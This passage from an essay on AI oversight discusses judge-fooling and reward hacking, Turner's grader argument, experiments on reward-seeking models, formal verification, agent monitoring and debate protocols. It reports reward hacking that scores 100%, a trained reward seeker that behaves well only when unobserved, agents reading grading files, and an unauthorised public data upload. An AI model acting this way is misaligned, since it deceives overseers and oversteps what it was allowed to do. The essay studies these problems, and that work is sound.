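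More capable judges have not solved the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that reason before giving a score train better models than judges that don't, but that a fairly weak model still learned to fool much stronger judges. Anthropic reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

A very high score can be a sign that the agent exploited the test. In the six sets of tests described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, every run in which the agent exploited the test scored 100%, while honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

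### Why approval discourages sound but strange solutions

Rewarding approval also teaches a system to avoid strange solutions that would have worked. In the example at the start of this section, the overseer approves all 600 familiar solutions and none of the 400 strange ones. Suppose training stops the system from proposing strange solutions but changes nothing else. The overseer's approval rate rises from 60% to 100%, but the share of solutions that are sound falls from 70% to 67%, because the strange solutions were sound more often than the familiar ones.

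In this example, the training looks like a complete success to the overseer. They also lose the chance to discover their mistake, because the system no longer produces the strange solutions that might have surprised them by working. Nobody has deceived anyone, and the system doesn't need to understand its overseer.

AlphaGo's developers rewarded it for winning games, which is a better basis for reward than approval. If they had rewarded it for pleasing commentators, it would probably have learned not to play move 37. Likewise, a program trained on Mario Krenn's first impressions would have learned to avoid the entanglement design that he thought was wrong.

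Theory also suggests that approval favours safe answers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a situation in which an evaluator compares two systems' answers and tries to choose the one from the better-informed system. A system that doesn't know the answer has to guess, and under some conditions it will tend to guess safe answers that the evaluator is likely to expect. An uninformed system should guess more conservatively if it already has a reputation for expertise. The analysis is about systems that lack knowledge, but a system that knows a surprising truth faces a similar choice if the evaluator is likely to mistake that truth for a wild guess.

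The strength of this effect depends on what else influences the reward. An overseer may approve a strange solution if it comes with a successful test. A system can then earn approval by making its solution easier to check, which is a benefit of training on approval. A developer might also choose to give up some strange solutions so that overseers can foresee what the system will do. But a developer who wants discoveries needs at least part of the reward to depend on results.

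### Is the mistake to build agents that aim at the score?

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that much of this trouble comes from a bad design choice. Many proposals for safe AI have one part of a system suggest plans and another part grade them, and they make the first part aim for high grades. According to Turner, such an agent aims for the grades themselves rather than what they are supposed to measure, so it will look for plans that the grader overrates, and a more intelligent agent will find more of them.

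He compares two children whose mothers want them to work hard at school. One comes to care about working hard, and the other about doing whatever his mother would *judge* to be hard work. At first they behave alike. As they become more intelligent, the second child starts to notice and exploit flaws in his mother's judgement, while the first has no reason to look for them. The first child may make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he would want to correct them.

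Turner thinks it is hopeless to build a grader that can withstand a comparably intelligent agent trying to fool it, and doubts that a smarter grader would help much. He would rather have agents that care about the result itself and consider a limited number of plans. The selection formula supports limiting the number of plans. With *s* = 2, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 5.8.

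He objects to agents that *aim* at a grade, not to people using grades in training, since a child can learn to value hard work partly from praise. Critics reply that the same difficulty then arises earlier, because somebody still has to judge the agent's behaviour while its values are forming, and errors in those judgements can produce slightly wrong values. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds, the agent may learn to value the pictures and then pursue them with all its ability. And if the agent considers only three plans, its training has shaped which three it thinks of.

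Turner answers that values do not have to be perfect. People love their families without an exact definition of love, and small flaws in an agent's values need not ruin everything it does. But an agent searching for a grader's worst error needs to find only one. The critics respond that a grader could also be imperfect but good enough that the agent never finds an error it can exploit. They think the comparison depends on how large the errors are in each case, which neither side has measured.

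Recent experiments suggest that training can produce agents that aim for a high score even when nobody designs them to. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined successive versions of an OpenAI model from a training run without safety training. They gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs about which programming style the grader rewarded. They also made each copy believe that the user or the company's leaders preferred the other style. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones.

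The same method showed that the honesty of a late version depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a separate example, a model asked for a random odd number saw a stray note suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a model on tasks it could cheat on. The model came to pursue high scores by harmful means but seemed well behaved when no grader was evident.

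These findings support Turner's claim that agents of this kind are dangerous, but they make his remedy harder to apply. If training on grades tends to create such agents, developers cannot avoid them just by deciding not to build them. An overseer would also struggle to recognize such an agent, because an agent that wants good grades behaves like one that wants good results as long as it believes somebody is grading it. The findings come from models whose developers had left out safety training or chosen tasks that allowed cheating, so they don't show that every trained model ends up this way.

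A system's errors can become more convincing even if it isn't aiming at the score. Nothing in Zhou's or Wang's results suggests that those small models reasoned about their judges. Training only had to keep whatever the judges accepted. Even an agent that wanted exactly what its overseers want could propose a strange solution that they wrongly reject, or make a mistake that looks right to everyone, including itself.

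## When can people check a solution they could not have found?

Overseers do not have to judge a solution by how it looks when they can check whether it works. Anybody can confirm that a completed sudoku is right, including people who had given up on the puzzle. Checking a given solution, as opposed to finding one, is usually called verification. Researchers disagree about whether people could verify most of the work they want from AI systems when they could not do it themselves. If they could, they would be able to oversee systems far more capable than themselves.

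### Is judging easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

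Leike's most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that has tested its own reviewing by sending the same papers to two committees. He estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees agreed on 77% of their decisions, compared with about 63% if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. The reviewers therefore picked up on real differences between the papers with about 1% of the effort of writing them, though two committees can also agree because they share a mistake.

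Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Buyers of food supplements can't measure what is in the pills, and many pills on the market are bad. An overseer who fears that a program will attack the computer it runs on can't run it to find out. Leike thinks rewriting such a program from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

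Factoring is a mathematical model of the optimists' view. Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks someone else to find the primes from the product. No published method could do this in a practical amount of time. But Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that checking a proposed answer takes a split second, because the checker only has to multiply.

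Computer scientists call these problems NP. If the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that anyone can check quickly. If the problem is whether a number has a 1,000-digit factor, the factor is the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. So for some of these problems, the gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it is smaller than most researchers had assumed.

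In *The NP genie*, Aaronson extends the idea to ordinary questions by imagining a genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person, whether or not they trust the genie. It could tell people where a missing airliner is, because they could go and look. A commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, doubted that such a genie could safely supply a plan for solving climate change, because people could check only whether the plan sounds good to them, and many plans that sound good would fail.

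### Why the analogy covers only some tasks

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Christiano, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP by definition contains only problems whose answers are quick to check. The comparison therefore shows only that checking is easier than finding on tasks where checking is easy.

He also gives an example in which a solution is easier to produce than to check. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. If a stranger hands over a complicated program and says it will stop, the recipient may have no way to confirm this.

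Commenters on Wentworth's post replied that the recipient doesn't have to accept every program. They can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop, and ask for a simpler one or for a proof. People avoid many hard checks this way. For example, most websites let visitors use only a few safe kinds of formatting, instead of trying to decide whether a visitor's web code is harmless. However, an overseer who sends back everything that is hard to check will also reject sound solutions, especially strange ones.

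Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when it has to cover every case, particularly if somebody is trying to fool the checker. A single input on which software fails proves the claim that it has a security hole, but the claim that it is secure requires it to behave properly on every input. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike relies on the first kind of claim when he says that confirming a bug somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Another commenter on Wentworth's post noted that fixing one reported flaw after another does not establish that none is left.

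One commenter asked for an example of a security hole that people would struggle to confirm even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would seldom notice such flaws if they existed, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence against them. The commenter answered that people could look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and could study fields where facts can settle the argument. In security, for example, someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. The commenter had also looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

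In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that he and Christiano have different expectations about AI mostly because they disagree about whether checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate nearly anything.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objects that inspecting a plan does not show whether its consequences will be good, because the plan has its effects through the real world, which people understand only partly. Checking a factor is easier because it requires knowing only the two numbers. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what he calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI later. He argues that any plan for such an act beyond present human ability would depend on facts people don't know, so they couldn't work out what the plan would do. Christiano calls this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident,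 citing researchers' ordinary experience.

That experience mostly involves people who try things out, whereas Yudkowsky describes someone who must approve a plan by reading it. That person could not tell from the blueprint that the air conditioner would work, but could tell after a minute beside the running machine. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people can safely test a solution before approving it.

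Being able to check a result also doesn't guarantee getting a good one. In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth describes an uncle who runs a septic-tank business and paid somebody to write an app for it. He could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell which developers would have done better. A reader countered that President Kennedy could have offered a prize for a Moon landing even though he could not have designed the rocket, because everyone would be able to see whether the astronauts came back.

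### A counterexample that fits in one post

Mathematics is a good place to test these arguments because AI systems now solve problems that people had failed to solve, and mathematicians can usually agree eventually on whether a solution is right. The easiest result to check came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The counterexample was short enough to fit in a single social media post, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes.

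The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a few numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, any two points that are close enough together go to different places. The conjecture held that two points far apart must then go to different places as well. Alpöge's map takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns these three:

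- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this. For the second point, the last expression is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is never zero. Working it out by hand is tedious, but everything cancels except the number −2.

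The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and explains why finding the map was much harder. The determinant could have contained terms up to the 18th degree, so about 1,300 coefficients had to equal zero at once, while each of the three polynomials had at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Trying combinations at random would almost certainly have failed.

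*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle on the day it was announced. An explanation of why the map works took a little longer. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. Once the polynomials are suitably scaled, nearby pairs give different cubics, because a small change to a pair cannot exchange its factors. The last step is to show that a certain three-dimensional collection of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can prove this by calculation, but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

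Mathematicians knew that the strange map was a valid counterexample before they knew why it worked, and part of the reason still looks like luck. This is what Leike and Christiano would hope for. But a counterexample is especially easy to check, because it proves that something exists by presenting it. Most results are claims about every case, so a person or a machine has to check an argument.

### Hundreds of arguments at once

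On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. A careful referee can easily spend longer than that checking one paper, so it can now take less time to produce such a paper than to judge it.

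OpenAI turned many of the arguments into Lean proofs that a computer can check, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the company promised to add more. But not every manuscript has such a proof, and according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI warned that some of those without one could contain problems.

The company promised to fix errors quickly, publish corrections as new versions, and keep the earlier versions public. But the number of corrections will be a poor guide to the number of errors, because people can correct only the errors they find. An expert can confirm a wrong sign fairly easily, but a missing case in a 50-page argument might go unnoticed for years, as such gaps sometimes do in human papers.

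In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, the writer recalls having stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details nine years earlier, long before AI systems produced unchecked arguments. When the writer heard of a new AI counterexample, the first question was whether anybody had formalised it in Lean, and at the time nobody had.

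### How a proof checker works

A Lean proof begins with definitions and a statement. For example, somebody might define an even number as one that equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*, and then state that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof is a procedure for turning evidence for the assumptions into evidence for the conclusion. Here it takes two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, supplies the whole number *k* + *m*, and uses an earlier theorem to show that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).

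A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the recipe follows from a definition, a basic assumption or an earlier theorem. The check is the same whether a model found the recipe by insight or after a billion bad guesses. It gives people a certificate for a claim about every case, which Wentworth's example lacked. The three lines about even numbers, for example, cover infinitely many sums.

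People still have to trust the kernel, which is software and can have bugs. In the talk *Lean*, Leo de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, points out that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof and check it independently. Hindustan Times reports that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. People also need to look for deliberate shortcuts. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* mentions the word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Lean gives a warning but then accepts everything built on the gap.

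The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has the harder task of confirming that the statement means what mathematicians intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, warns that a bad translation can produce a valid certificate for the wrong theorem. Some of Lean's conventions make this mistake easy. In its standard library, 1 divided by 0 equals 0, and 2 − 3 equals 0 for counting numbers. Somebody who forgets this may state a theorem that differs from the one in the textbook. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement follows from them.

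OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as both a paper and a Lean file, which a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the proofs in the paper and the file do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean file solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, people who study the paper to learn why the result holds are reading an argument that no computer has checked.

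The other case concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a property called the mass gap. OpenAI announced a proof of existence and described it as part of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University does not dispute the Lean proof but objects that it shows only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted "the existence of Yang–Mills theory" could not have noticed the difference.

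Checking the statement is still much less work than checking the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a person no longer needs to follow every line of a machine-made proof, but does need to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. For a famous conjecture, these may fill a few pages, and many people have already examined the definitions. For a newly invented theory, they may be long and unfamiliar, and people will then have the same trouble judging the question as they would judging a strange solution.

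### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. A proof can show that no input will make a program crash, even when there are far too many inputs to test. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need around 10²² years to get through them all.

Such proofs have long taken too much labor to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs can reduce that labor, and people don't have to trust those systems, because the proof assistant's kernel checks their proofs like any others.

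A proof of this kind covers only the property its authors chose to state. For example, they might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided it does one thing at a time. That would rule out a common and dangerous kind of bug, but it would not cover longer inputs or several tasks running at once, or show that the program's answers are correct. If the authors state these limits, an overseer can decide whether they matter for a particular use, which is harder to do if they say only that the code is safe.

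Memory safety is also unusually easy to define, whereas nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer or a healthy patient. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* accepts that formal proof is sometimes useful but warns against overstating what it can do, and doubts that explicitly written programs will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. A proof about an insulin pump's control program would have to assume something about how bodies respond to insulin, and no kernel can check that assumption.

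### Testing without understanding

When nobody can state the goal formally, people can still try a solution and measure the result. Medicine relies on this. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without agreeing on how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Regulators approved lithium for mania although its mechanism was unknown. They generally ask drug makers to show that a medicine works and is acceptably safe, whether or not anybody can explain how it works.

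The evidence comes mainly from randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients at random to get either the drug or a placebo or the usual treatment. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference in outcome too large for luck to explain must come from the drug. An overseer can follow this reasoning without knowing any chemistry.

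People had to invent that method. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, had plenty of money to offer for a vaccine but no standard way to tell whether one worked. Wentworth observes that placebos still easily fool patients. Whether people can check a solution therefore depends partly on which methods of checking exist, and people can improve those methods. Wentworth advises researchers to learn more about alignment themselves, because they will get better at judging an AI system's work on it.

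Trials can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one injury. If it injures one in 10,000, the same trial has a 74% chance of including none. Trials can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But when researchers also counted deaths, in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, they found that 63 of 755 patients taking either of two such drugs had died, against 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

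Tests of AI agents often count only the final result. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents in an isolated environment and used software to log every program the agents started, every file they opened and every computer they contacted. The log doesn't depend on the agent's own account, which can leave out what its helper scripts do. The researchers gave three recent models 77 tasks and ran each task three times.

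They then looked at the tasks on which all three runs passed the tests. In 18% of these cases, the agent did things unrelated to the task. In 7% it read the files used for grading, and in 17% it reached the result without using the developers' guidance. Ignoring guidance may be harmless, or even sensible if the agent knows a better way. Reading the grading files is more worrying, because passing the tests can then be no evidence of what the agent would do without those files.

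One agent had to find the fabricated entries in a list of references. It noticed that three entries had odd-looking identification numbers and tried to look them up, but its attempts mostly failed. One database returned only loose matches, and a web search returned nothing usable. The agent reported the three entries as fabricated and passed all nine tests. Its answer was right, but it might also have reported a real article with an unusual number as fabricated.

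Bühler and colleagues also describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without permission, only to get a link it could cite. A test of the final answer would have missed this. Their monitoring detected four of the five types of attack they tried and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. It works best for clear prohibitions, such as never reading a private key, because a single logged action is enough to prove a violation.

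Monitoring and trials both assume that what happens during the test resembles what happens later. Unlike a drug, an agent may behave differently when it believes somebody is grading it. Even if it doesn't, a solution can fail under conditions the test did not include, as Thompson found when his evolved circuit began to fail on a cool evening.

### Sorting tasks by how well people can check them

Three properties of a task determine much of what an overseer can do. If people can state exactly what counts as success, a calculation or a proof may show whether a solution is correct. If results appear quickly, people can test the solution by trying it. If they can undo bad solutions, they can tolerate accepting some by mistake.

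| Task | Can people state success exactly? | Do results appear quickly? | Can people undo a failure? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample in algebra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Calculation |
| Software free of memory errors | Yes, within stated limits | No, rare inputs may matter | Often, but not a theft of data | Formal proof |
| New layout for a website | Partly | Yes | Yes | Trial on a few users |
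| Drug for a short infection | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Randomised trial |
| Drug to prevent dementia | Mostly | No | Partly | Long trial, with early signs that may mislead |
| Pension reform | No, people disagree about the aim | No | Slowly | Local trials and open argument |
| Release of an engineered organism | No | No | Probably not | Contained experiments, which leave much unknown |

The last two properties depend on each other, because people can't undo a failure before they notice it. Suppose an unsound solution does harm *h* each day, people notice after *d* days, and undoing it adds harm *c*. The total harm is *H* = *hd* + *c*. An overseer should require the probability of soundness to be at least *H*/(*B* + *H*), which rises with every day that a failure would go unnoticed. Let the benefit *B* be 100, *h* be 5 and *c* be 10. If people would notice a failure after two days, *H* is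 20 and a probability of 17% is enough. If it would take them 178 days, *H* is 900 and they need 90%.

An overseer can therefore try many strange website layouts that will probably fail, but needs strong evidence before releasing an organism. Starting small also helps, since a trial on 1% of users keeps *h* low while people observe the results. None of this works well against a system that is trying to get a bad solution approved, because it could choose one whose harm appears late. For this reason, *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers the difficulty of evaluating AI systems' work separately for systems that are working against people and systems that aren't.

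Christiano's argument from research and development relies mostly on tasks where people can run experiments and recover from failures. A pivotal act allows neither, so Yudkowsky can be right about pivotal acts even if Christiano is right about nearly everything else. They still disagree about whether anybody will need such an act, and the ease of checking ordinary work doesn't settle that.

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* notes that some parts of AI safety research are easier to evaluate than others. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike gives examples where researchers can measure progress, such as testing whether automated attackers can still get past a set of safeguards. He expects people to be able to read and understand the work of an AI researcher about as good as they are. But he writes that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people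 don't understand what models are doing. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without a clear measure of success and made little progress.

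## Can AI assistants help people judge work beyond their own ability?

When people can't prove or test a solution they have to judge, they could ask another AI system for help. Suppose a programmer has to approve a long, unfamiliar code change and has a second model review it. The reviewer flags one function as returning a wrong value. The model that wrote the change defends it by citing a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The programmer can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the change. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show how a person might judge work too complex to check in full.

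Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people judge work beyond their own ability. Many of these methods split a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller ones the person can make. But the AI assistant may also be wrong or misleading, and a person who needs its help will have difficulty noticing.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second AI system criticise the first one's work. People who can't recognise good work may still be able to judge it once its flaws are pointed out. But an alleged flaw may not be real, so the first system may have to explain what is wrong with the criticism, and the second what is wrong with that reply. The debate continues until a person can decide.

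### How a debate works

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards one system at the other's expense, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

Here is how this might work for a strange plan. Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city. One route is a narrow road followed by a motorway, and the other is a motorway followed by a narrow road. Each motorway always takes 45 minutes. A short bridge joins the routes halfway, so drivers can take both narrow roads and avoid both motorways. Alice proposes closing the bridge to make everyone's journey *faster*. Her argument has three steps:

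1. Each narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it.
2. With the bridge open, all the drivers take both narrow roads, so the journey lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.
3. With the bridge closed, they divide equally between the two routes, so it lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Bob has to choose one step to attack. Suppose he says that step 1 is false and that a narrow road takes one minute for every *200* cars. The judge can settle this from traffic records without thinking about the rest of the plan. If Bob is right, the journey takes 40 minutes with the bridge open and 55 with it closed, so the plan would do harm. If he is wrong, he loses, and the judge has some reason to trust steps 2 and 3 as well, because Bob would have done better to attack one of those if it were false. (The effect is real. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described it in 1968.)

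This reasoning depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can show where it holds.

A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose Alice says there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds.

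In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can settle. A judge who can only check answers directly can handle NP problems, whose answers have short proofs that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough rounds of perfect debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

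The judge also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. In a small first experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. They argued by revealing real pixels, one at a time, to a third program that acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

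In the prime-counting debate, Bob knows which half is wrong, but debaters often don't know which part of an argument is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people played every role. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

For example, a computer can quickly test whether a huge number is prime without finding its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two huge primes, but Alice says that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which one. To find out, they would have to make progress on factoring the number,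 which could take longer than anyone can wait.

The judge can't solve this by checking a few steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 50 will find it only 5% of the time. The judge also can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. When Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob can still say there must be an error somewhere. Whether or not Alice is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who objects to it but can't say where it fails.

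Barnes and Christiano constructed such arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater starts with a conclusion and looks for a natural-sounding claim to support it. The claim should be true if the conclusion is true, and have about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is false. The debater asserts this claim, then defends it in the same way. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

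### Estimating where the errors are

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that the judge can settle. Alice earns a reward if Bob's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, or with the judge's verdict, in the direction she named.

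In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so he gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice could profit from this only if she knew which claim was false. If she picks one at random, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. After another split into ten, the error falls to about one point. So Alice gains very little from a flaw she can't find.

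An honest Alice must also be able to win, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two assumptions for this. Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim that might come up, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any particular claim.

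For example, suppose two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps and fails when any one of them is false, ρ is 100. An honest Alice is then guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. With five levels and ρ = 4, that minimum is about one in 4,000. With ρ = 100, it is one in a trillion, which would be far too weak a signal to train on. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so Alice can introduce only a few at a time.

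If Alice can't find a stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true. Strange solutions may be especially prone to these false rejections. An air conditioner won't cool if its compressor fails or its refrigerant doesn't behave as its designer expected, so an argument that it works may fail if any one of its steps does. A proof checker can handle a long chain of essential steps, but only if somebody can state the whole problem formally.

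The theory is still changing. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) then showed that debates of this recursive kind can efficiently settle exactly those problems whose conclusions don't depend too delicately on the answers to smaller questions. In its protocol, Bob only has to understand Alice's argument well enough to pick questions that strongly affect the conclusion, without judging whether any of her answers are right.

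### How well judges do with debates

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. Two copies of a language model that had the story argued for different answers over three rounds. Software marked any quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judges knew to trust only those quotations. In a comparison setup called consultancy, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

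| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Making the single adviser more persuasive made the judges less accurate. Human judges were especially reliable when they were confident. They put their confidence at 75% or more in about two thirds of their judgements, and 94% of these were right.

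This result depended on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge would have had no way to tell.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models as judges. The judges always did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a random side to argue. Compared with letting the judges answer alone, debate helped consistently when only the debaters could read a relevant text, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

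How an assistant presents its help can also change how much people trust it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether statements were factually correct. When they saw one model's complete judgement, they tended to rely on it too much. Seeing two contrasting judgements reduced this overreliance, but when the model was right, people then did no better than they did without its help. They may have ignored both judgements.

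The newest human trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), did not use hidden texts. In it, 507 people without expertise in the subjects judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, then chose again after reading arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

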